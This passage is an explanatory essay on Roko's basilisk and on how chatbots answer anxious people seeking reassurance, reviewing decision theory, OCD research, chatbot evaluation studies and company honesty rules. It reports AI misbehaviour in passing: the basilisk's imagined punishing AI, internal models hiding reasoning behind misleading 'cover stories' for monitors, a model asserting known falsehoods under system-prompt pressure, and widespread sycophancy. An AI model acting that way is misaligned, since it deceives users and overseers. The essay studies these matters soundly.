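In July 2010, a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong. He imagined a benevolent AI, built to do what humanity would want on reflection. It could do so much good that it would want to exist as soon as possible. In the key passage, quoted on the Alignment Forum's reference page *Roko's basilisk*, he suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but didn't give all their spare income to the cause. He meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. Most people now hear a version that isn't limited to donors.

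The argument first assumes that the AI would carry out its threat. The obvious objection is that it would gain nothing by doing so. By the time the AI exists, Callum will have either helped or not, and punishing him would use up resources without changing that.

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, weakens this objection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends defecting. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you and will do whatever you do. Then you each get either $10 or $1, so cooperating is better even though your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice.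 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed a theory that recommends cooperating in such cases, and Wei Dai later developed another.

Roko applied the same reasoning across time. If a person today could predict the AI as exactly as a copy would, the person's decision to help and the AI's later decision to punish would be linked, and the AI might then have a reason to follow through. Yudkowsky accepts that theories like his weaken the first objection for this reason. His stronger objections are to the argument's other requirements.

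One of these is a victim who gives in. A future AI has no reason to threaten people who won't act on the threat, just as a kidnapper has no reason to take a hostage from a family that will never pay. Yudkowsky made this point in an angry comment on the original post, where he recommended accepting deals that benefit both sides and ignoring all blackmail. Callum thinks about the threat every day, so he might not see himself as someone who ignores it. But the AI gains nothing if he only thinks about it and makes silent promises, because neither builds an AI.

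The argument also requires Callum to know the AI's mind extremely well. An AI that could influence him would prefer to bluff, because it would then get his help without having to punish anyone. It has a reason to follow through only if he can tell a bluff from a real commitment. For that he would need something close to a copy of its reasoning, and he has only a story about an AI that he read on a website. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge to be blackmailed like this, even if they were trying to arrange it.

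Finally, the argument depends on one particular AI making one particular demand. Other AIs are just as easy to imagine, such as one that punishes everyone who helped the first, or one that punishes people for giving in to threats. Callum can't obey them all, and he can't tell which, if any, will exist. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion considered whether rival AIs might agree to reward people for building any AI, but pointed out that no human could work out the terms of such a deal.

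The best counter-reply places the threat in the present. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* starts from the theory that minds are computations, which implies that a person's experiences could be part of a simulation. In its thought experiment, you decide whether to create a simulated person who faces this same decision and will suffer for answering no. Someone who answered yes may already have created you, so answering no could make you suffer. This avoids the objection that punishment comes too late, and the creator of a simulation could know its victim perfectly. But there is no evidence that Callum is in such a simulation. He also still knows nothing about what its creator wants, and it might want him to refuse.

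Another defence is that even a tiny chance of a terrible punishment should outweigh everything else. Pascal's wager makes a similar case for believing in God, and the journal article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* treats thought experiments of this kind as a form of implicit religion. The usual reply to Pascal applies here too. There is also a tiny chance of being punished for helping the AI, which by the same logic is a reason not to help. The two chances can't be proved equal, but nobody has given a good reason to think that punishment for not helping is more likely.

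### How firm a denial?

A chatbot can give Callum a much firmer answer than it can give Owen. It can truthfully tell Callum that the argument fails, that there is no good reason to expect the punishment, and that he doesn't need to do anything about it. The argument fails if any one premise is false, so he doesn't have to find every objection convincing. Yudkowsky, quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, puts the chance of a benevolent AI torturing people who didn't help it at "~0", which in ordinary conversation means "no".

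The denial is not a proof, because philosophers still disagree about decision theory and nobody can show that no AI will ever do something cruel and pointless. It also covers only the basilisk argument. Owen is asking whether AI might harm people for other reasons, and it would be dishonest to present a "no" about the basilisk as a "no" to that question.

Someone looking for reasons to keep fearing Roko's basilisk can find them in its history. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years, and outsiders concluded that the site's members believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that most members rejected it. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake". In a 2014 statement, he said that so far as he knew, the basilisk didn't work, but also that he was withholding some further objections in case discussing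 them helped someone repair the argument. He meant this as ordinary caution with a possibly harmful idea, but at two in the morning Callum could easily read it as a sign that the experts are hiding something.

### A sleepless reader

Good arguments don't always end the fear. The LessWrong reader who was losing sleep over the basilisk knew that others had already discussed its validity at length, and said the post wasn't meant to reopen that debate. The reader wanted to know how other people had stopped the idea from taking over their lives.

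Most of the replies refuted the basilisk anyway. People told the reader not to negotiate with terrorists, and argued that humans can't predict a superintelligent mind and that the basilisk was another version of Pascal's wager. One person, who had never really spiralled, hoped that anyone who had reasoned their way into the fear could reason their way out.

The reader had already thought of one of the main objections. The original post mentions that the AI might punish people for failing to reject its blackmail. To a calm reader, this possibility cancels the threat, but this reader described feeling paralyzed because both choices now seemed dangerous. The refutations could also give someone seeking comfort new worries. When someone dismissed the basilisk as too unlikely to matter, another contributor replied that unlikely events can matter if the stakes are high enough, and then gave a different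 reason for rejecting the argument.

One reply addressed the reader's question by distinguishing how much sense an idea makes from how a person responds to it. It suggested that some people feel they can be at peace only when they have a perfect answer, with a rebuttal to every possible rebuttal, but that other responses are available, including not caring. This is a stranger's opinion rather than a tested treatment, and most frightened people can't stop caring on request. Still, it matches what therapists see in people who can't tolerate uncertainty, and it explains how Callum can know the refutations by heart and still be afraid.

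### The chatbot as a witness

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they are assessing, and the companies that make chatbots have a very large one. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic has since gone public. A calm answer from its chatbot about whether AI is dangerous might suit the company, but so might an alarming one, if the critics are right that fear raises its value. So Owen can't correct for the bias simply by assuming that things are worse than the chatbot tells him.

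A chatbot's statements about its own intentions are even weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that Owen thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. He asks whether it would ever hurt anyone, and it answers no. A safe model would answer no 99% of the time. A dangerous one might do so 95% of the time, because its makers trained it to be polite or because answering no helps it gain people's trust. Owen's estimate should then fall only from 5% to about 4.8%. There is some reason to worry about deception, since Mills reports that, according to her sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

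Even an honest chatbot has no special knowledge of what later models will do. It didn't design them, and being the same broad kind of technology doesn't let it speak for them. Callum and Owen have no way to check a promise that AI means them no harm, but they can check the chatbot's arguments. Callum can judge for himself whether an AI would gain anything by punishing him, and Owen can look up the surveys.

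## What changes when the reassurance comes from a chatbot

If Owen asked his sister Ruth about AI, she might answer him twice, but by the fourth question she would be annoyed, worried about him or asleep. A chatbot will still answer patiently at the fortieth question. Two groups of clinicians argued in 2026 that this could make chatbots a stronger source of compulsive reassurance than people. We have found no study that tests whether OCD gets worse when someone takes their doubts to a chatbot, but researchers have measured how chatbots reply to people who want reassurance about other things.

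### A source that doesn't get tired

In *npj Digital Medicine*, Ashleigh Golden and Elias Aboujaoude published a model of how general-purpose chatbots could keep OCD and anxiety disorders going. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, lists the processes Golden and Aboujaoude think a chatbot can strengthen: intolerance of uncertainty, avoidance, reassurance seeking and compulsions to find things out.

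Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who treats people with OCD at Stanford, described what changes when reassurance comes from a chatbot in an interview with Hepburn, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* Chatbots are always available, sound sure of themselves, and tend towards sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They also don't make a person feel awkward for asking again. When someone asks a partner three or four times whether the stove is off, the partner stops answering and the conversation becomes embarrassing, which may be unpleasant but ends the questioning. Aboujaoude thinks that once a person has had instant relief from a chatbot, nothing less will calm them when the doubt returns.

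One of Aboujaoude's patients used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip because he needed to be certain of the best route, departure time and price. With a chatbot, it took him 10 to 12 hours. A colleague or travel agent would have lost patience, but the chatbot could always suggest another improvement. Aboujaoude also believes that chatbots have caused anxiety in some people who had none before. He and his colleagues are still studying this, and his evidence so far is what he has seen in his clinic.

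### The value of a slow answer

Zaboski and colleagues at Yale have a similar theory that is more specific about what makes an answer harmful. They use "therapeutic friction" to mean the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that exposure therapy relies on. This friction comes from the person's surroundings. Owen may be able to tolerate doubt, but he gets no practice if an answer always arrives before he has to tolerate any.

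In their account, the amount of friction depends on how quickly an answer arrives, how far it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the fear, how much effort or discomfort asking involves, and how many times the person can ask before the source refuses. Ruth is a poor source of reassurance in all these ways. If Owen rings her at midnight, she takes a while to pick up, says that she doesn't think so but isn't an expert, hasn't read about the resignation that upset him, and makes him feel guilty for waking her. She won't reassure him again tomorrow. A chatbot replies within seconds, at length, about that resignation and his daughter's age, and he can ask as often as he likes without feeling guilty.

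Zaboski and colleagues add that friction isn't good in itself, and that an environment that never gave answers wouldn't be ideal either. They also think a person who answered instantly, confidently and without limit would do the same harm as a chatbot that did so.

An honest chatbot can't give Owen much certainty about AI, so by this account it should reassure him less about AI than about stoves. But it can give him any number of uncertain answers. In the experiment about the dinner candles, students who imagined a vague reply felt a stronger urge to ask again. Ruth's yawning might still end the conversation after she gives a vague reply, but when a chatbot gives one, Owen has a reason to continue and nothing in the conversation gives him a reason to stop. This argument is based on the theory, and nobody has tested it.

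### How a chatbot might undo therapy

Zaboski and colleagues describe three ways a chatbot could remove friction. The first is the strength of its reassurance, which they suggest is supernormal. Biologists use that term for a stimulus that draws a stronger response than the real thing. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a parent's beak for food, but they peck harder at an oversized painted one. A relative's answer is only as certain as the relative happened to sound, but a chatbot user can reword the question or regenerate the reply until it matches the doubt exactly.

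Another route is sycophancy. Zaboski and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues that found it in five commercial assistants across four different tasks and traced it to training on human ratings, which reward the answers people like. A sycophantic chatbot can reinforce a user's fear, soothe it, or do both. If someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, it may list unlikely ways this could happen and then add something soothing. The person came to therapy to learn that the fear was wrong, and now has a fluent answer that supports it. When Owen asks whether the optimistic experts have a motive for playing down the danger, agreeing with him would make him more afraid and soothing him would bring brief relief, but he would probably keep typing either way.

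The last route is accommodation, in which the chatbot takes the place of the relative who answers the same question every night. A therapist can invite a relative to a session and explain why the answers should stop, but can't do this with a chatbot. Ruth can also notice that her brother is in trouble, while a chatbot doesn't reliably detect when its answers have become part of a disorder. Zaboski and colleagues note that this varies between products.

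This comparison may overstate how often families refuse to give reassurance, since accommodation is very common among parents of children with OCD. People who can't get reassurance from one person also tend to try another, and szeth's rereading didn't involve a chatbot. A chatbot may therefore be a more convenient source of reassurance that anxious people could already get, and we don't know how much the extra convenience matters.

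### What nobody has tested

Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on. They argue from the resemblance between a chatbot and an accommodating relative, but they also make six predictions and say what result would count against each.

Two of the theory's predictions concern the reassurance loop. The first is that people will want reassurance again sooner after getting it from a chatbot than after getting similar reassurance from a person. Researchers could test this by timing how long the same people take to ask again after each kind. The second is that speed, certainty, tailoring and repetition cause the harm, rather than the use of a machine. To test this, researchers would give everyone answers through the same channel and vary whether the answers are hedged, tailored or delayed, and whether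 the number of new versions is limited. This experiment would be especially useful to chatbot companies, because they can change all of these things.

The other predictions are about therapy. A sycophantic reply during an exposure exercise should reduce how much the patient learns from the exercise. Cutting down on reassurance from AI should help patients about as much as cutting down on accommodation by relatives. Patients' AI use should explain some of the differences in their progress that homework records can't. Why patients use AI should also predict their progress better than how many hours they use it. Zaboski and colleagues accept that their case would be weaker if hours turned out to be the better predictor.

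Until someone does this work, chatbots may also be distorting trials of other treatments. A patient who does an exposure exercise and then asks a chatbot whether everything is all right, without telling the researchers, may not improve, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the exercise failed.

### Hailey's case

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the most detailed clinical description of this pattern so far. Armstrong's patient, whom she calls Hailey, was in her mid-twenties and had generalised anxiety disorder and depression, not OCD. Hailey began using ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, when her boss suggested it for emails to customers. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails. She would often ask it whether a draft sounded aggressive, change the draft, and ask "How about now?"

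She also asked it questions it couldn't answer. She uploaded messages from a man she was dating and asked whether he was losing interest. After a breakup, she asked whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together. While she waited to hear from graduate schools, she asked it to predict whether they would accept her. Asking made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop. She asked several times a day when her life was uncertain and could go days without asking when it wasn't. She never used it to choose presents or plan birthdays, because she trusted her own taste in those things.

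Hailey knew that chatbots tend to agree with people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. Some replies began with a warning that they would be hard to read, which made her trust them more. She still kept asking, "Are you just saying that?" Telling a chatbot to be blunt may therefore make its reassurance more convincing without reducing a person's need for it. Owen could do the same by demanding the "brutally honest" odds of extinction, then asking whether the chatbot had really been honest.

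Hailey herself raised the problem in therapy, saying she was worried about becoming dependent. She had once written essays in a few hours after a night out, but now she stared at the screen. When Armstrong asked whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, she decided it was mostly the confidence.

Armstrong thinks ChatGPT probably reinforced Hailey's anxiety because, unlike a friend, it never cut off her questions. But Armstrong doesn't claim to have shown this. She relied on her own observations and Hailey's account, without standard measures, and Hailey had doubted herself and sought reassurance long before she used AI. Even at her worst, Hailey kept up her job and her friendships.

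The little evidence from larger groups doesn't settle whether anxiety or dependence on chatbots comes first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Those who were more anxious or depressed were more dependent on AI later, but dependence on AI didn't predict worse mental health. This suggests that anxious people are drawn to chatbots, and doesn't support the idea that chatbots make them more anxious. However, the study measured dependence in general, so it didn't distinguish a student who relies on AI for homework from one who asks it forty times whether she is ill.

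### Four chatbots and 360 requests

Wang's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University measures most directly how chatbots answer people who want reassurance. Wang collected about 1,900 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as anxiety, OCD, relationships and careers, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to identify the 959 that asked for reassurance. On a sample of 100 posts, the model's labels matched those of three human readers about as closely as the readers' labels matched one another.

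Wang turned 360 of these posts into messages to a chatbot. A third were about threats to health or safety, a third about decisions, and a third about relationships or the writer's own worth. Four models each replied once to every message: GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two open-weight models, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which anyone can download and run. GPT-5.4 then checked all 1,440 replies for four behaviours that might feed a reassurance loop and four that might interrupt it. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies in which GPT-5.4 found each behaviour.

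| Behaviour in the reply | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *May feed the loop* | | | | |
| Excessive certainty | 82 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
| Deciding for the user | 78 | 61 | 99 | 93 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 91 | 69 | 3 | 1 |
| Endorsing the feared belief | 23 | 35 | 46 | 32 |
| *May interrupt the loop* | | | | |
| Admitting limits | 53 | 38 | 17 | 24 |
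| Helping users judge for themselves | 51 | 46 | 26 | 34 |
| Naming the reassurance-seeking pattern | 20 | 38 | 19 | 23 |
| Turning to ways of coping | 51 | 29 | 56 | 52 |

All four models usually gave people the certainty they wanted. Qwen and Gemma tended to give it without hedging and end the reply there. The two commercial models hedged more but usually invited another message. Claude was the most likely to point out that the person was seeking reassurance, though it did so in fewer than 40% of its replies.

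A single reply often discouraged reassurance-seeking and also offered more reassurance. A 21-year-old who was terrified of having ALS, a fatal nerve disease, wanted to hear that thinking about the disease couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 said that it couldn't, suggested seeing a doctor once, and correctly explained that people with health anxiety soon want more reassurance. It recommended slow breathing or a walk, but then offered to go through the person's symptoms and help work out whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS.

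The same example shows a problem with the scoring. The reply was right that thinking about ALS doesn't cause ALS, but the judge still marked that part as excessively certain, which Wang defines as going "beyond what can responsibly be inferred". So some of the replies counted in the 68 to 98% were firm because the facts justified it. The label for prolonging a conversation is also broad. Someone leaving a ten-year relationship asked for confirmation that it wasn't a mistake, and Claude replied that "no answer I give will truly settle this for you." It ended by asking what the person's gut told them, which the judge counted as mildly prolonging the conversation, though a therapist might well have asked the same question.

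GPT-5.4 also scored its own replies along with those of the other models, and Wang warns that it may have favoured replies in its own style. It gave itself the highest score for admitting limits. But it also judged that it prolonged more conversations than any other model and that its replies were too certain more often than Claude's, so favouritism can't explain its worst results. A more serious weakness is that human readers checked how it selected the posts but not how it scored the replies.

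The test also stopped after a single reply, the point at which a loop usually starts. Wang cites another study in which models moved towards the user's position as the user kept pressing over several turns. If this happens with reassurance, a chatbot that begins by telling Owen extinction is unlikely could end up telling him it won't happen.

### Conversations with simulated patients

A larger study, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), did follow whole conversations. It introduced SIM-VAIL, a method in which one AI model plays a troubled user and talks to the chatbot under test. The study appeared first as a preprint and then in *Nature Medicine* in August.

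The researchers wrote instructions for 30 simulated users by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting approval for something risky or becoming dependent on the chatbot. One simulated user with OCD kept asking for guarantees that a feared event wouldn't happen, and asked again whenever the doubt came back. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in all. Another model then rated the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including an overall score for concerning behaviour.

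Overall concern was highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Across the six aims, concern was lowest when users wanted reassurance or quick relief. OCD conversations became more worrying when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or wanted help making rituals more efficient. An example of the second would be Callum asking for the shortest set of rebuttals to Roko's basilisk that he could recite on the bus.

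The chatbots' behaviour tended to get worse as conversations went on, though more slowly with OCD than with mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues think replies that each seem supportive can add up to harm if they keep reinforcing whatever maintains the person's condition. Their example for OCD is a reassurance loop about contamination.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, reports a more hopeful result from the published version. When the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, the chatbot's later replies were safer. The benefit lasted for five further turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. If reassurance works the same way, the second reply to Owen could strongly affect the replies he gets for the rest of the night. But the study measured only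 what the chatbots wrote and involved no real users, so it doesn't show whether safer replies make people feel better.

SIM-VAIL's judge could also have favoured a related model. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the scores, and the chatbot with the lowest score for concerning behaviour was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also played the simulated users. Weilnhammer and colleagues had an OpenAI model score all the conversations again, and its results were very similar (a correlation of 0.9), which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. They also compared the scores with a psychiatrist's and, in slides for a talk in March, reported an agreement of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrist in the preprint was Weilnhammer himself, but Oxford reports that the published scores also agreed substantially with clinicians' scores.

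Oxford warns against using the results to estimate how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to bring out bad behaviour. Few real people steer a conversation so persistently, though someone in a reassurance loop may be nearly as persistent.

### Clinicians in character

Macao News (2025) describes a similar test of the free version of ChatGPT-5 by King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, working with the *Guardian*. Researchers played characters with mental health problems, some of them taken from role-play exercises in training textbooks. One character was a teenager with suicidal thoughts, and another had symptoms of psychosis. There was also a woman with OCD, and a man who thought he had ADHD.

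The chatbot responded well to the milder problems, but in more serious cases it failed to notice risky behaviour or challenge delusions. These role-plays, in which people played the characters, agree with SIM-VAIL's finding that psychosis brings out some of the worst replies. But a few role-plays with one chatbot can't show how often it makes such mistakes. Severity is also a poor guide to what matters in OCD. A reply to a woman with OCD could be kind, accurate and free of obvious danger, yet still feed her compulsion if it is the tenth answer to the same question.

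### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Wang found that chatbots usually give too much reassurance to people who seek it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' behaviour was least concerning with these people and with users with OCD in general. Both findings can be right, mainly because the studies scored different things.

Wang counted how often a behaviour appeared, while SIM-VAIL's overall score reflects how concerning or dangerous the behaviour was, such as deceiving a user or endorsing a harmful act. Suppose Owen asks whether the researcher's resignation means that the end is near, and a chatbot replies, "No. You and your daughter are completely safe." Wang's judge would mark this reply as excessively certain, and it would count as much as any other such reply. It would probably get a low overall score in SIM-VAIL, especially compared with a reply that encourages a manic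 user to stop sleeping.

SIM-VAIL has a separate scale for reassurance loops, on which repeatedly telling a person with OCD that they are "100% safe" counts as a bad reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues also looked at which kinds of risk occurred together, and found that conversations with OCD users leaned towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance, and away from harm to others. So the problems in these conversations tended to be the kind Wang was counting. The low overall score means that users with OCD were in less danger than users with psychosis, but it doesn't mean that the chatbots handled their questions well.

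The number of turns matters too. Wang's test would have covered only the chatbot's first reply on Owen's bad night, which was honest about the disagreement among experts and did nothing wrong. The trouble began with later replies. Wang's messages also often made the person's distress and earlier reassurance obvious, for example by mentioning that a doctor had already told them they were fine, while Owen's first message gave no such clue. SIM-VAIL's ten-turn conversations are closer to Owen's, though they would have covered only part of his night.

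The studies had no models in common. SIM-VAIL covered older ones, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that newer models were generally safer, except for xAI's Grok. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because Wang tested later ones and still found plenty of reassurance. The closest models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, which caused the least concern in SIM-VAIL, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least certain of Wang's four. The two studies used judges from rival companies, which makes it more believable that these models really are more restrained. But Wang's judge still found Sonnet 4.6 too certain in about two-thirds of its replies.

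Neither set of results is a reliable guide to what Owen would see today. The companies have since released newer models, and Zaboski and colleagues point out that a product can change without notice, so two people who use it in the same month may get different treatment. Wang also gave the models only a minimal standing instruction, whereas a company can add many of its own to the public version.

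### No test about AI itself

We have found no test that used fears about AI. Wang's messages fell into six topics: health, outside threats to safety, careers and study, personal choices, relationships, and being a bad person. A post about AI could have been counted as an outside threat, but Wang reports no results for AI. The instructions for SIM-VAIL's users with OCD mention harm, contamination, taboo thoughts and checking. None of the clinicians' characters in the Macao News account fears AI.

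Chatbots may well respond differently to fears of AI catastrophe. In Wang's test, they admitted their limits most often when a message involved a threat to health or safety. They might do so even more with Owen, since nobody can rule out the danger he fears. His chatbot might then score better on Wang's scale than one that reassures a person with health anxiety, even if it answered him all night.

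Callum's case would cause the opposite problem. A chatbot that told him firmly that Roko's basilisk doesn't work would be right, but a judge like Wang's might mark it down for excessive certainty, as Wang's did with the reply about ALS. A fair test would need to score the truth of an answer separately from how often the chatbot repeats it. Researchers could adapt SIM-VAIL by writing one simulated user who fears extinction and another who fears the basilisk, and running both conversations well beyond ten turns. They would also need a third user who asks about AI risk out of curiosity, because a chatbot could do well with the first two by refusing to discuss the subject with anyone.

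## What company rules and professional guidance tell assistants to do

Suppose Owen has had four answers about AI and extinction by one in the morning. He types a fifth request: "Please, just tell me AI isn't going to kill everyone." Nobody has tested how chatbots respond to this, but chatbot companies publish rules about honesty, distress and dependence. Those rules prohibit a false promise, but they give much less guidance on whether to repeat a true answer that Owen has already had four times.

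OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT handles distress. In December 2025, Anthropic published a post on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and how the company had reduced sycophancy. Neither mentions OCD, compulsions or reassurance seeking. The wellbeing instructions that Anthropic published for two Claude models in autumn 2026 also omit these topics, although they cover suicide, disordered eating, mania and psychosis.

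### How binding the rules are

OpenAI's main set of rules is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models can do, and acknowledges that current models don't fully meet it.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, but warns that Claude might not always live up to it.

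Anthropic also writes system prompts, standing instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation. They are more specific than the constitution and change more often. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Owen is asking about that night's news, so his chatbot may well be searching the web and following an unpublished version.

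### The kinds of distress that companies test

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI. Clinicians compared replies from an updated GPT-5 with those from the older GPT-4o. Automated tests compared the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
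|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Reduction in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired replies in automated tests, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Desired replies in automated tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT goes wrong in everyday use. They do show a large improvement, judged by guides OpenAI itself wrote to define a desired reply. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, and they might disagree even more about a fifth polite answer to Owen, because it would contain nothing obviously dangerous.

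Owen doesn't fit any of the three areas well. He isn't psychotic or suicidal. Emotional reliance sounds closer, but OpenAI's example of it is an exclusive attachment to the chatbot that harms someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Owen is losing sleep, but he has no particular attachment to the chatbot and would take the same answer from his sister or a search engine. A model trained to detect attachment could easily miss him.

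One of OpenAI's sample replies, written for a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, would suit Owen badly. The reply includes a firm denial, an assurance that his thoughts are "100% your own", breathing exercises and a question about which part of the experience frightens him most. Clinicians may be right to prefer this for someone with a delusion, but it would give a person caught in a reassurance loop a guarantee, a long comforting explanation and an invitation to send another message. A chatbot therefore needs more evidence than the user's fear before using a reply meant for another condition.

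Anthropic's post includes figures on suicide and self-harm that are relevant to Owen's case only in that they cover what happens after the first message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately 98.7% of the time when a single message showed clear risk, but 78% of the time in test conversations with several turns. Anthropic also had the model continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, some of them badly, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. In those, it responded appropriately 73% of the time. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 86% in the multi-turn conversations and 91% in the continued ones. The tests differ in difficulty as well as length, but they suggest that good first replies don't guarantee good later ones.

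Anthropic used the same method to test for sycophancy, and here the newer models usually didn't change course. Opus 4.5 corrected the direction of the conversation 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations for bad earlier replies, so some conversations may have needed no correction. Even so, the company acknowledged a lot of room for improvement. It attributed the differences between models partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive.

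That trade-off matters by the time Owen asks a fifth time. A warm model that has already answered him four times will tend to answer the same way again, but if a model pushes back, he may feel that it has turned on him. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to how Claude would do today, but the problem isn't specific to one model.

### Honesty when someone pleads for comfort

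OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec describes truthfulness as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI doesn't want a model's factual claims to change with the mood of a conversation, so Owen's distress should not change what the chatbot tells him about the risk.

Owen's "just tell me" could be an explicit instruction, but it is more sensible to read it as a question, so the default applies. If he had asked for a bedtime story in which AI turns out well, the chatbot could write it without deceiving him. But he wants the chatbot to say that his daughter is safe because that is true. He would get little comfort from a sentence it wrote only because he ordered it to, and within minutes he would probably ask whether it had meant it.

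OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Owen's case looks like one of these. The Spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. By that standard, a chatbot can't hide experts' disagreement from Owen to help him sleep.

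In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, so the March account of truthfulness probably still holds. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Few people would need an example to see that a chatbot shouldn't promise Owen that AI is safe. An example of a truthful answer that had become harmful through repetition would be more useful.

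Anthropic's rules also imply that Claude shouldn't make false promises, even out of kindness. Askell and Carlsmith count honesty as part of being ethical, which they generally rank above being helpful. They want Claude to care about a user's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, says Claude may decline to give a simple yes or no on a complex or contested issue and explain why a short answer wouldn't be appropriate. Anthropic includes this mainly for moral and political questions, but it would fit Owen's first request for a plain "no". By his fifth request, the explanation would be a problem, because he has already asked what "unlikely" means and another paragraph about why nobody can be certain would give him more words to question.

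Models don't always follow rules on honesty. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to follow system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false. The publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. That pressure came from a company's instructions rather than a frightened user, so the finding doesn't show that the model would give in to Owen.

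OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. If it keeps that promise, it can't quietly instruct ChatGPT to play down the danger of AI, either when talking with anxious users or for the benefit of its investors.

Honesty rules govern what a reply contains, but by the fifth request Owen's main difficulty is how many replies he has had. He could keep asking even if every reply were truthful.

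### Reliance that a person would endorse

The constitution comes closest to Owen's problem when it discusses reliance. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude not to encourage people to use it or depend on it more than is good for them. They compare the ideal to a trusted friend and add, "We don't return to such friends because we feel a compulsion to". They probably mean compulsion in the everyday sense, since the passage is about apps designed to hold people's attention. But the word also describes Owen well, because he keeps returning to the conversation without enjoying it.

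Their test is whether the person, on reflection, would endorse relying on the chatbot. For example, someone who asks Claude for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. Owen probably wouldn't endorse his reliance at breakfast, when he thought about how little he had learned since the first answer. At one in the morning, he might insist that he needs just one more answer. The chatbot has to guess what he would think later, and a bad guess could be patronising.

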